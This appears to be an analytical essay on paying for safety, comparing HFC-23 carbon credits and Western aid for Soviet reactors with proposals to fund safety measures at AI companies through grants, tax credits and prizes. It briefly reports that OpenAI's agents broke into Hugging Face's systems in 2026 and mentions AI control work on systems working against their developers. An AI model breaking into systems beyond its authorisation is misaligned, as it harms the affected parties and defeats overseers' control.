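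The Fund says it has prevented greenhouse gas emissions for 7 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The estimate appears to count every tonne that poorer countries avoided. If they would have made half of those cuts without the Fund, each tonne it prevented would have cost 14 cents, which is still very cheap.

### Carbon credits for a waste gas

The CDM let projects in poorer countries earn credits by cutting greenhouse gases. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Richer countries could buy credits to meet their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty.

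Some of the first projects destroyed HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, which is a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. A plant usually produces 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Plants in poorer countries had released the gas, while the main producers in richer countries had begun destroying it voluntarily. The CDM treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits.

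A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with a waste rate of 3% would produce 300 tonnes of HFC-23. Destroying all of it would earn 3.51 million credits, worth $35.1 million at $10 each. According to Chinese government data in Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, an incinerator costs $4 million to $7 million, and running it costs $5 to $9 per kilogram of HFC-23. The plant would therefore spend $1.5 million to $2.7 million a year running the incinerator, and the credits would repay the cost of installing it in under three months.

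*Unchecked* (2024), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, cites a 2007 estimate by the law professor Michael Wara that HFC-23 credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost about €100 million. The credits would have been worth more than the Multilateral Fund has approved for all its projects since 1991. Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's largest HCFC-22 producer, earned about $187 million from credits in the 2012 financial year and $15.5 million from selling refrigerant. It used its profits from the credits to build a chemical complex that included another HCFC plant.

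Governments also benefited. China taxed the credit revenue at 65% and had collected an estimated $1.98 billion by the end of 2012, mostly from HFC-23. This gave it a reason not to require plants to destroy the gas. The CDM gave credits only for cuts that would not have happened anyway, so a law requiring destruction could have ended the payments and the tax revenue.

### How plants responded

The CDM also limited which plants could earn credits and how many they could earn. Only plants with an operating history from 2000 to 2004 could take part, which stopped companies from building new ones to earn credits. The HCFC-22 production used to calculate a plant's credits could not exceed its output in its best year of that period. The plant could claim credits for HFC-23 waste equal to at most 3% of that production, or its lowest annual waste rate in the period if that was lower.

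But within those limits, the plants had little reason to produce less waste. DuPont, a US chemical company, had warned the CDM's experts about this in 2004 and reported a waste rate of about 1.4% at its American plant. If the imaginary plant matched that rate, it would produce 160 tonnes less HFC-23 a year and lose $18.7 million in credits.

Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 163 monitoring reports from these projects. At eleven plants, the waste rate stayed at or just above the level that earned the most credits. Before the scheme, most plants' rates had varied much more. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual quota, then cut production or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year.

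Two plants provided a better test of whether the credits affected the waste rate. Each had used up its quota but kept producing HCFC-22 for a period when it could earn nothing from HFC-23. Both plants' waste rates fell well below the level at which they normally earned credits, in one case to 1.1%. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits, and concluded that the CDM's rules largely determined how much HCFC-22 they made.

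The CDM Methodologies Panel, which advised the CDM's board, was more cautious in its *Note on AM0001*. It pointed out that waste rates also depend on the age of the catalyst and how hard a plant is running. But it found that the plant with the 1.1% rate was making a typical amount of HCFC-22 at the time, so a change in output is unlikely to explain that rate. It also found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached their quota.

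These responses mattered for the climate because each credit allowed its buyer to emit a tonne elsewhere. If a plant created extra HFC-23 and then destroyed it, its emissions did not fall, but the buyer could still emit more. Some plants partly made up for this by destroying more gas than they could earn credits for, including at least some that they would otherwise have released. These uncredited cuts may have offset much of the excess crediting and made the scheme less damaging to the environment than the plants' behaviour suggests, but buyers still paid far too much for the cuts they got.

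According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, two Russian projects that earned credits under a related scheme greatly increased their waste gas in 2011, after the caps on creditable gas were removed. The waste rate at one plant rose from around 1% before it joined the scheme to more than 4%.

An AI funder could create the same problem by paying a developer generously for each dangerous flaw it removed from a model, as with bounties for open-source repairs.

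### Lower limits and a European ban

The CDM's board suspended the crediting rules in 2010. CDM Watch (2011) describes a proposal to lower the maximum creditable waste rate from 3% to either 1.4% or 1%. Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2%. For the imaginary plant, still producing 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, the choice would have made a large difference:

| Creditable waste rate | Annual credit income at $10 each |
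|---|---|
| 3% | $35.1 million |
| 1.4% | $16.4 million |
| 1% | $11.7 million |
| 0.2% | $2.3 million |

Only the lowest rate would have brought the payment close to the plant's running costs of $1.5 million to $2.7 million. It would also have removed the reason to produce extra waste, because no plant had achieved a rate that low.

The board adopted revised rules in November 2011 and chose 1%, according to UNFCCC's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). But existing projects could keep using the old rules until their current crediting periods ended. At the same meeting, the board renewed a South Korean project that could receive up to 4.3 million credits under the old rules, according to PR Newswire's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*.

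The European Union, the largest buyer, banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market from 2013. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) argues that profits from the credits encouraged plants to keep making HCFC-22, which itself damages the ozone layer. European money was therefore rewarding HCFC-22 production while European governments were paying the Multilateral Fund to phase it out.

### After the payments stopped

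The plants' owners could still threaten to release the gas. China made this threat while Europe was considering the ban, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases*. After other carbon markets followed Europe's ban and the price of credits collapsed, many of the companies involved threatened to stop destroying HFC-23.

The credits had paid for the incinerators many times over, but an owner who could lawfully release the gas saved money by switching the incinerator off. The imaginary plant would save $1.5 million to $2.7 million a year. The refrigerator factory has less reason to go back to CFCs once it has new equipment and the treaty has cut off the supply. A one-off payment therefore works better for a change that is hard to reverse than for a safeguard that costs money every year. In AI, filtering dangerous material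 out of training data is closer to re-equipping the factory, while employing a team to monitor a model is closer to running an incinerator.

Global HFC-23 emissions fell from about 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 tonnes in 2009, when many plants were earning credits. They rose to 14,500 tonnes in 2014 as the payments ended. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) suggests that plants switched off some, but not all, of their incinerators, and that new plants without full controls added to the rise. India allowed its producers to release the gas from the end of 2013 until October 2016, when the government ordered them to destroy it at their own expense.

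### What the Fund paid for the same gas

The Multilateral Fund later paid for HFC-23 controls too, including at a plant that had earned credits under the CDM. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that the plant's owner, Quimobásicos, a Mexican producer partly owned by the US company Honeywell, earned $136.2 million from credits between 2006 and 2011. In 2021 the Fund approved about $3.8 million for Mexico to control the plant's HFC-23. In return, Mexico had to limit emissions to 0.1 kilograms for every 100 kilograms of HCFC-22 by 2022. The Fund probably paid less partly because the plant had already been destroying the gas under the CDM, but that can't explain most of the 36-fold difference.

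Paying close to cost did not guarantee results. In 2013 the Fund agreed to give China $385 million for the first stage of its plan to phase out HCFC production. China promised only its "best efforts" to manage by-products such as HFC-23. Companies built 13 new destruction facilities, and China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 98% in 2017.

Atmospheric measurements did not match these reports. Stanley and colleagues calculated that global HFC-23 emissions should have fallen to 2,400 tonnes in 2017 if China and India had made the cuts they reported. The measurements implied emissions of about 14,900 tonnes. Either China had not made most of its reported cuts, or plants somewhere were making large amounts of HCFC-22 without reporting it, or both.

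Since 2020 the Kigali Amendment has required countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", but it doesn't define the phrase or set penalties. The head of the Ozone Secretariat told Inside Climate News that the treaty's staff take the amounts countries report at face value. Although destroying the gas costs Chinese plants only about 30 to 60 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, HFC-23 emissions were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2023. That was five times what countries had been reporting.

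Scientists found the gap using a network of remote monitoring stations, which do not rely on reports from plants or governments. They traced about 40% of the emissions to eastern China. The network has too few stations to measure emissions from India, Russia or the rest of China.

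## Western money for Soviet-designed nuclear reactors

In the 1990s, Western governments paid to make Soviet-designed nuclear reactors safer while trying to persuade the countries that owned them to shut them down, and each aim made the other harder to achieve. The ozone fund, by contrast, paid factories to give up a harmful process.

In 1986 an explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine spread radioactive material across Europe. Eight years later, 58 Soviet-designed reactors were still running in the former Soviet Union and nearby countries. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994), a report by the US Congress's audit office, Western experts thought 25 of them fell well below international standards and would cost too much to upgrade. Fifteen were RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and ten were VVER-440/230s, an early pressurised-water design. None of the 25 had a containment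 structure, a steel-lined concrete shell meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident.

The G7 agreed on an emergency plan in July 1992. The next year it set up the Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which invests in formerly communist countries. The bank managed the account under the donors' direction. By June 1994, 13 countries and the European Union had pledged about $157 million to it.

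This was a small part of the about $1.9 billion that the United States and 20 other countries and organisations had contributed to the safety of these reactors by late 1999, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000). The G7's wider programme set no closure dates and did not make aid depend on closure. But the account's grants came with conditions, so donors saw them as their best chance of linking aid to closure.

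### Safer reactors that run for longer

Suppose an old reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and its owner will close it in five years. The total risk is about 0.5%. An upgrade that halves the annual risk cuts the total to 0.25%, provided the reactor still closes on time. If the upgrade leads the owner to run it for 15 years instead, the total rises to about 0.75%, which is higher than if the donors had not funded the upgrade.

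Donors tried to avoid prolonging the reactors' lives by paying for training, fire protection and monitoring equipment, and refusing to replace major components. In June 1999, for example, the US Department of Energy turned down a Russian request for a new steam valve at a VVER-440/230 because it might extend the plant's life. But even a fire door can help an owner argue that a reactor is safe enough to keep running. Safety training can also make a plant more profitable. Operators at Khmelnytskyy, a newer Ukrainian plant, told GAO that practice on a US-funded simulator had helped them handle an incident without shutting down and losing $600,000 in electricity sales.

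Safety experts from four European countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the aid had encouraged owners to keep running the most dangerous reactors. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping to modernise the country's plants, including those the donors wanted closed.

The US State Department's coordinator for nuclear safety replied that the donors had never meant to extend the reactors' lives. They had thought the immediate danger justified the aid, and recognised only later that the aid might keep the reactors open. They had little excuse for missing this, since the head of the US nuclear regulator had raised the problem in Congress in October 1993, and GAO repeated the warning a year later.

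### Three promises to close

The account's main recipients outside Russia were Bulgaria, Lithuania and Ukraine. The table shows what each agreed to and when its reactors closed. The Chernobyl figure covers a much larger G7 package, not just the account's money.

| Plant | Money | Promise | Way out | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria: four VVER-440/230s | $28 million grant, 1993 | Phased closure from 1998 or earlier | Not enough replacement energy | Two in 2002, two in 2006 |
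| Ignalina, Lithuania: two RBMKs | $38 million grant, 1994 | One reactor to stop by mid-1998 | A new licence from Lithuania's regulator | 2004 and 2009 |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine: two RBMKs still running in 1995 | About $2.3 billion in expected loans and grants | Whole plant to close by 2000 | Ukraine said closure depended on the funding | 1996 and 2000 |

In 1991 the IAEA recommended closing the four oldest reactors at Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Bulgaria shut two of them for about 18 months to make repairs, then restarted them. The account's grant paid for safety equipment. Earlier EU aid of nearly $14 million had covered training, spare parts and wiring repairs, and the United States supplied fire engines.

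GAO gives two versions of what Bulgaria promised in return. In one, all four reactors would close by 1998. In the other, Bulgaria would start decommissioning two of them that year, with no date for the others. In both, closure depended on finding other sources of energy, which Bulgaria could not afford to develop. A Bulgarian official was soon talking of running the first two reactors until 2004 and the others until 2010 to 2012, according to the *Source Book* (1997) of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's policy organisation.

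Part of Lithuania's grant for the Ignalina plant paid for studies. About $1.3 million went on accident analyses, according to the International Nuclear Safety Center's *Ignalina Plant International Exchange/Assistance*. Another $27,000 supported a Russian institute that specialised in RBMKs. Lithuania had asked the institute to check whether the planned improvements would harm other parts of the reactor.

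Lithuania's safety authority then issued the new licence, which let the first reactor run until it needed a major upgrade, around 2005. Lithuania thus kept the reactor open without breaking the agreement. The regulator may have had good technical reasons, but the donors had let part of the recipient's government decide whether the promise applied. An AI developer's promise to withdraw a model unless its own safety committee approves it would have the same weakness.

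**Chernobyl.** The account began paying for safety work on the plant's last working reactor, unit 3, in 1995. Since 1998 it has mainly funded a store for used fuel and a plant for treating liquid waste, according to the EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*. Ukraine needs both facilities to clean up the site, so funding them is less likely to prolong a reactor's life than funding upgrades.

Ukraine's 1995 agreement with the G7 mentioned about $2.3 billion but did not commit the donors to specific sums. Ukraine understood it as a promise to help finish two newer reactors, which would have containment structures. In 1999 Ukraine's first deputy energy minister complained that the G7 wasn't paying, and said he would advise the government to keep Chernobyl open unless the G7 paid.

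The plant's managers didn't want it to close either, and about 6,000 people worked there. The United States was paying for a $30 million heating plant to keep the site warm after closure. US contractors told GAO that the local fire department was holding up permits because Chernobyl's management owed it money, and that the managers were in no hurry to settle the dispute. A US-funded laboratory meant to employ former plant workers had about 25 employees, with a goal of 100.

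The EBRD eventually approved a $215 million loan towards a $1.48 billion project for the two newer reactors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the loan required confirmation that Chernobyl had closed permanently. Ukraine shut unit 3 on 15 December 2000. The account's grants had paid for equipment before closure, while this condition let the bank withhold the loan, which Ukraine wanted, until the reactor had closed.

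### What the reactors were worth

The grants were small compared with the value of the electricity the reactors produced. Kozloduy's four older reactors had a combined capacity of about 1,760 megawatts. If they ran at 60% of capacity and electricity was worth $25 a megawatt-hour, they would have produced about $230 million of electricity a year, and the $28 million grant would equal about six weeks of output. On the same assumptions, Lithuania's $38 million grant would equal about ten weeks of output from one of Ignalina's 1,500-megawatt reactors.

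These prices are illustrative, and many customers in the region did not pay their bills. But even at a third of these prices, the grants would have been worth less than eight months of electricity. A government that gave up a reactor would also have to replace its power. Kozloduy's six reactors, including two newer ones, produced nearly half of Bulgaria's electricity. Nuclear power supplied 83% of Lithuania's electricity in 1997, and nuclear-generated electricity made up 15% of the country's exports in 1992.

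A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions estimated that replacing the highest-risk reactors would cost about $21 billion. Pledges to the account by mid-1994 came to less than 1% of that. They weren't enough to fix the reactors either, since the IAEA's head of nuclear safety thought significantly improving RBMKs would cost $50 million to $100 million per plant.

An EBRD official admitted to GAO that the grants were too small to determine whether a country closed a reactor. Paying the grants in instalments, with verification before each payment, as the ozone fund could, would not have changed that.

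### Closure as a condition of joining the European Union

Bulgaria and Lithuania wanted to join the EU, which was much more valuable to them than a grant. The EU required candidates to close reactors that they could not upgrade to international standards at a reasonable cost.

In December 1999 Bulgaria's prime minister announced that the first two Kozloduy reactors would close before 2003. The EU commissioner responsible for enlargement said this met the conditions for opening membership talks, according to European Sources Online (1999). Bulgaria shut both on 31 December 2002. By then it had also conditionally agreed to close units 3 and 4 in 2006, as BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* reported at the time. It closed them at the end of 2006, immediately before joining the EU.

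Lithuania's commitments became part of its accession treaty. A protocol required the first Ignalina reactor to close before 2005 and the second by the end of 2009, according to the Council of the European Union's *Union support for the nuclear decommissioning assistance programme in Lithuania*. The 1994 grant had set no date for the second reactor. Lithuania closed that reactor five years after joining, when the EU could no longer threaten to keep it out. But closure was now a duty under EU law, which no Lithuanian regulator could cancel by issuing a licence.

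Slovakia provides the best evidence that EU membership mattered more than the grants. It had two VVER-440/230s at its Bohunice plant. It turned down an EBRD loan for two new reactors because the bank wanted it to close the old ones and raise electricity prices by a third. In November 1999, it agreed to close the old reactors in 2006 and 2008 to meet the EU's requirement, although no funding was linked to closure at the time. Slovakia may have expected the money it later received for decommissioning, so the comparison isn't perfect.

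Russia had no prospect of joining the European Union. The EBRD's Nuclear Safety Account paid about $79 million for upgrades at three Russian plants under agreements that required safety studies and licences but set no dates for closing the reactors. In 1998 the EBRD concluded that Russia's regulator did not feel bound by the conditions. All eight of the high-risk reactors at those plants were still in service in 2000.

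By the end of 2023, a separate fund for Kozloduy had received more than €1.2 billion, according to the EBRD. This is over 40 times the 1993 grant, without adjusting for inflation and exchange rates. The fund pays for dismantling the four reactors and for reducing the effects of their closure on Bulgaria's energy supply.

By the end of 2010, the EU had committed €2.85 billion to the eight closed reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, an average of about €356 million each, according to Elektor's *Auditors criticise decommissioning of nuclear reactors in Eastern Europe*. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, still found that decommissioning was slow and the funding insufficient.

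### Whether the upgraded reactors were safe enough

The owners argued that the upgrades had removed the need for early closure. In its first report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Bulgaria said that further work would bring Kozloduy's older reactors to "an acceptable level" by international practice for reactors of their generation. It planned to run them for the rest of their working lives. It also cited a 1994 visit in which the IAEA found that the plant had fully carried out about 150 of some 160 recommendations on how staff ran it.

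The donors replied that better equipment and training could not correct the basic design. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the VVER-440/230's system for confining an accident could handle only one broken four-inch pipe, and would vent straight into the atmosphere if a larger pipe broke. Western European regulators also concluded that no upgrade could fully resolve the design flaws and lack of containment in Ignalina's RBMKs, according to the EBRD.

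Both sides could be right about the facts, because Bulgaria compared its reactors with others of the same age, while the donors compared them with Western ones. A senior Bulgarian safety official accepted that the two oldest reactors had unfixable flaws. Bulgaria had a better case for the other two, which included many safety features of a later Soviet design, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bulgaria*, an industry source. The EU still required Bulgaria to close them.

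To show progress, Lithuania presented estimates of how often an accident might happen at one of its RBMKs, but several US experts thought the presentation misleading. Such estimates vary widely with the data and software used. An owner who wants to keep a reactor running can choose favourable assumptions, and a donor who wants to show results may be reluctant to challenge the resulting estimate.

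### What the auditors found

The donors could not show how much their money had improved safety. In 1994 GAO found that completed projects made up only 7% of the $785 million in reported aid. Many early projects were studies or training, and there was too little reliable data on the Soviet equipment to compare its safety before and after the aid. Western contractors had also refused some work because they feared lawsuits if a reactor they had worked on later had an accident.

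In 1998, the European Court of Auditors examined the EU's own nuclear safety programmes, which were separate from the account, and found that the European Commission had spent less than half of the roughly $980 million set aside. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EU's eastern safety work attacked*, the court's president said it was "not possible to judge whether there had been any actual progress". The court also criticised the Commission for failing to agree with Russia on which reactors would close. According to an audit passage quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE (1998), Western consultants charged 10 to 15 times as much as equally qualified eastern European experts.

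The Commission accepted some of these criticisms, rejected others and pointed to its programmes' achievements, according to CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety*. It had some outside support from a 1999 conference, where experts from 32 countries and organisations agreed that a decade of aid had made the reactors safer, with the most progress in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia and the least in Russia. Many of these experts came from governments that had given or received the aid, but they also knew the plants well.

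Since 2014 alone, the EU has provided about €600 million in grants for nuclear safety in other countries. In March 2026 the Court of Auditors found that the Commission still had no up-to-date strategy for this aid and did not monitor it rigorously, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors regrets lack of EU strategy and follow-up*.

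## Proposals to pay large AI companies for safety measures

The grants that Western donors offered Bulgaria and Lithuania were worth only a few weeks of their reactors' electricity. A donor who wanted to pay a large AI company to take more care would have a similar problem, because the company's business is worth far more than any likely grant. One solution is to pay only for measures that cost the company very little.

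### Buying what costs the company little

In November 2025, a forum writer proposed paying large AI companies for safety measures, such as very good physical security at data centres. The proposal was on a list of ways to spend far more money than AI safety charities had at the time. Another item was to hire 50 leading researchers at $100 million a year each and 200 junior ones at $10 million each, for a total of $7 billion a year. The writer thought donors still had much better options and meant the list for when those ran out.

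The writer also doubted that donors could pay enough for costlier measures, especially if company valuations kept rising.

Part of the appeal for a large funder is that these proposals could save staff time. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the foundation gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, through more than 200 grants. It describes its grantmakers' time as scarce. A single contract to secure a group of data centres could absorb as much money with far less staff time.

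There seems to be no public record of a donor paying a frontier company for a specific safety measure, though the parties could have kept such a contract private. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was for general support. IFP has proposed government contracts with frontier companies, which would come closer to paying for a specific measure. More often, AI companies fund outside research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. An industry fund also pays for independent research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

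### The price of 1% of revenue

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). A safety measure that took 1% of that revenue would cost $500 million a year, more than three times the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025.

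Other donors add to the total, and Coefficient Giving also funds work on AI policy. The main funders will give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to an informal tally, so $500 million would be more than a quarter of that. The tally may be too high because it includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, which warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

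Revenue is only a rough guide to what a company would accept. OpenAI is losing money and struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, and Forlini cites a report that it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. It might therefore welcome $500 million, but that would cover only about four days of its cash burn, and OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

Measures that delay or weaken a product cost much more than guards and locks. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was about 20% below its internal target, a shortfall of roughly $1 billion a month, reportedly in part because customers disliked its new model, GPT-6.2. A safety measure that made a model noticeably worse could do similar damage. A delay would cost less, since customers would keep paying for older models. If OpenAI lost a tenth of its revenue during a six-week delay, the delay would cost it about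 $580 million.

High valuations make it more expensive to compensate AI companies for measures that reduce their profits, such as a delay. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). If a measure reduced the company's expected future profits by a thousandth, shareholders would lose about $1.5 billion. Physical security stays affordable as valuations grow, because the wages of a data centre's guards don't rise with the share price.

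Some donors' wealth will rise with those valuations too. The Counterfactual, a blog on AI policy, notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that the OpenAI Foundation holds $180 billion in equity. This weakens the forum writer's doubt, but it would be odd for a company's shareholders to pay it to adopt safety measures. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so it could presumably get the company to adopt a cheap measure without paying for it.

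Even security becomes expensive at the highest levels. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a 2024 talk by the head of the research nonprofit Palisade Research, uses a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. Level 3 stops well-resourced criminals, and level 5 stops the best national spy agencies when they badly want to steal a model. The speaker judged that most companies were between levels 2 and 3, and guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. That would be $20 billion a year for a company that spends $60 billion. The guess is rough and nearly three years old, but even a tenth of that sum would exceed the roughly $1.8 billion that the main funders may give to AI safety this year.

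### When a company adopts a cheaper measure

A donor can also pay to reduce how much usefulness a developer loses by adopting a safety measure. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes when such payments should work. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost.

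Suppose a developer will accept a 5% slowdown in its work. Monitoring its AI agents would slow it by 4%, and reviewing their code more strictly would slow it by 3%, so it can't do both. If a $5 million research project reduces the slowdown from monitoring to 2%, the total falls to 5% and the developer adopts both. Other developers can use the same invention, whereas a donor who paid one company to accept the slowdown would have to pay again every year and pay each of its rivals separately.

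The model fits a developer that shares the donor's worries but is rushing because of competitors. It also fits a developer that doesn't share those worries but will make concessions to people who do, such as safety-minded employees who might quit. This second case requires that those people choose the concessions, because they will ask for the measures that reduce risk most relative to their cost.

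The model fails when the developer is trying to satisfy someone with different beliefs. A company under public pressure will choose whatever calms the public most cheaply, even if another measure would prevent more harm. Redwood Research therefore suggests that campaigners also consider how easy a measure is to explain and verify, and which groups like it. Good physical security, for example, is easy to verify because an inspector can see it.

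A donor that pays for safety measures could become one more party the company has to satisfy. If a foundation pays a company for each safety test it runs, the company has a reason to run many easy tests. The foundation gets good value only if it knows which tests matter or hires someone who does.

### Whether the company spends the savings on capabilities

A grant is most likely to displace a company's own spending when the safety work is commercially useful. If business customers demand models that are harder to trick, a company will pay for that work anyway, and a foundation's $50 million grant frees the company to spend $50 million on chips to train a more capable model.

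One critic thinks outside funders are now more likely to pay for safety work that AI companies would have done anyway. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, which gave companies stronger commercial reasons to prevent visible failures without outside help. The critic advises against funding anything that an AI company might produce by itself within a couple of months.

The critic's second argument would apply even if the company spent every dollar on extra safety work. Visible failures alarm customers and governments, who then demand more safety. A donor who pays to prevent such failures reduces that pressure. But a donor who followed this argument would let people suffer preventable accidents in the hope that politicians respond well, and they may not. The critic accepts that the argument stops applying once AI systems are capable enough to take over, since there might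 be no chance to respond after the first serious failure.

If a developer has a fixed allowance for safety, as in Redwood Research's model, a donor who covers one measure leaves room in the allowance for another. Redwood also argues that a developer that shares the donor's concerns will spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful, because further speed matters less to it. Redwood adds that this effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to competitors.

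Which account is right depends on how the company sets its budget, which outsiders rarely know. The sums are also small. The $50 million in the example is 0.1% of OpenAI's annual revenue, so spending it on chips instead would hardly change the race. The greater loss is that the donor could have spent the money on something else.

Supporters of paying companies can reply that some measures would never happen without payment. This is true of measures that bring the company little or no commercial benefit, and the donor needs to find the cheap ones. The table uses made-up figures for three measures and calculates the cost of delay as above.

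| Measure | Annual cost to the company | Benefit to the company | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-centre security | $20 million | $30 million | None, because the company would do it anyway |
| Records and staff time for outside investigators | $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Six-week delay to a new model | $580 million | $30 million | $550 million |

Only the second measure is a good purchase for a charity. The November 2025 proposal's example may belong at least partly in the first row. A model's weights are among a company's most valuable possessions, and according to the Palisade talk, companies will probably reach level 3, or perhaps level 4, out of self-interest. A donor could pay for protection beyond that, but should first ask to see the security plan the company had already approved.

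### A tax credit for safety research

Governments can afford to pay much more than charities. In March 2025 ARI proposed its 25% US tax credit for companies that raise their spending on AI security research and responsible development, publish their findings and maintain a public scaling policy for managing risk. The credit would expire after ten years so Congress could review whether it worked.

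The proposal leaves unclear whether the 25% credit applies to all of a company's safety spending or only to the increase. If a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million, the credit would be worth $35 million on the whole amount but only $10 million on the increase.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explainer from ARI, applies the rate to all qualifying spending. But its example treats the result as tax-exempt income, which is worth much less than a credit of the same amount. At the 21% US corporate tax rate, exempting $35 million of income saves the company $7.35 million.

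The cost to the public also depends on how much of the $40 million increase the credit caused. The last column is for the case where the company would have raised its spending to $130 million without the credit.

| Version | Value to the company | Public cost per extra dollar if the credit caused the whole increase | Public cost per extra dollar if it caused $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit on all $140 million | $35 million | $0.88 | $3.50 |
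| Credit on the $40 million increase | $10 million | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| 25% of all spending as tax-free income | $7.35 million | $0.18 | $0.74 |

A credit on the whole amount would also reward tiny increases. A company that raised its annual spending by $1 million each year, from $100 million to $110 million over the credit's ten-year life, would collect about $264 million and do $55 million more safety work in total than if it had stayed at $100 million. If the credit covered only the increases, the company would get $2.5 million. But a company that jumped to $140 million and stayed there would then be paid only once for a permanent improvement.

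Companies could also relabel other work as safety research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment*, studied a Chinese policy that gave firms large tax cuts if their research spending passed a threshold. They estimate that 24.2% of the research spending firms reported was relabelled expenses. If the same share of the imaginary company's $140 million were relabelled, only $106 million would go to actual safety research. The public would then pay $35 million for about $6 million of extra safety research.

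AI companies may relabel more or less than Chinese firms did, but ARI's definition is broad enough to allow a lot of it. Its eight research areas include data privacy, fairness and "effective human-AI interaction". A team that makes a chatbot easier to use could plausibly claim to work on the last of these. Haykel argues that published findings would let outsiders check whether the credit was supporting meaningful research. Publication would help expose work with no safety value, but a product team can also publish a respectable paper, and companies could redact findings for security reasons.

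Chen and colleagues also found that thresholds work better than ordinary tax credits when relabelling is common. This gives some support to ARI's use of a threshold, although ARI would base it on the company's own past spending, which the company controls. A subsidy tied to certified safety would avoid the relabelling problem, but it is unclear whether anyone could certify safety.

The requirement for a public scaling policy would change little, because California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier companies to publish similar frameworks. A company without taxable profits also can't use an ordinary tax credit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, according to Landymore. Haykel suggests letting loss-making developers receive the credit as cash or sell it to another company.

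ARI hoped to get the credit into the Republicans' 2025 budget bill. Axios (2025) thought a financial incentive had better prospects than a rule, since Republicans had almost no interest in regulating AI. The bill became law that July without the credit, judging by the business provisions that Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*.

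The law did help AI companies in other ways. It let businesses deduct the full cost of domestic research immediately, whether the research makes a model safer or more capable, and raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25% to 35%. Lawmakers still propose AI-related tax incentives. An April 2026 bill from Rep. Lieu's office (2026) includes one for training employees in cybersecurity, though its purpose differs from ARI's.

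### Promising to pay for results

Unlike grants and tax credits, which pay for effort, *pull funding* pays for a result, so the funder owes nothing if nobody achieves it. The simplest form is a prize. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it. Competitors bear the risk. Teams spent over $420 million trying to win a later prize for landing on the moon, but it expired without a winner.

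A $10 million prize would attract university groups and start-ups, but OpenAI takes in that much in less than two hours. The Counterfactual suggests prizes of $1 billion, about a week of OpenAI's revenue, for solving key technical problems. Even a prize that large wouldn't oblige any company to use the invention it pays for.

An *advance purchase commitment* comes closer to paying for use. The funder promises to buy a product, or to top up its price, if someone makes one that meets a published standard. This addresses the hold-up problem, which Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) analyse in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. If a manufacturer has already spent $300 million on a vaccine factory and each dose costs $1 to make, a donor can offer $1.10 per dose, and the manufacturer will do better to accept than to leave the factory idle. A manufacturer that expects this will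 never build the factory. If the donor commits to a good price beforehand, the manufacturer can build with more confidence.

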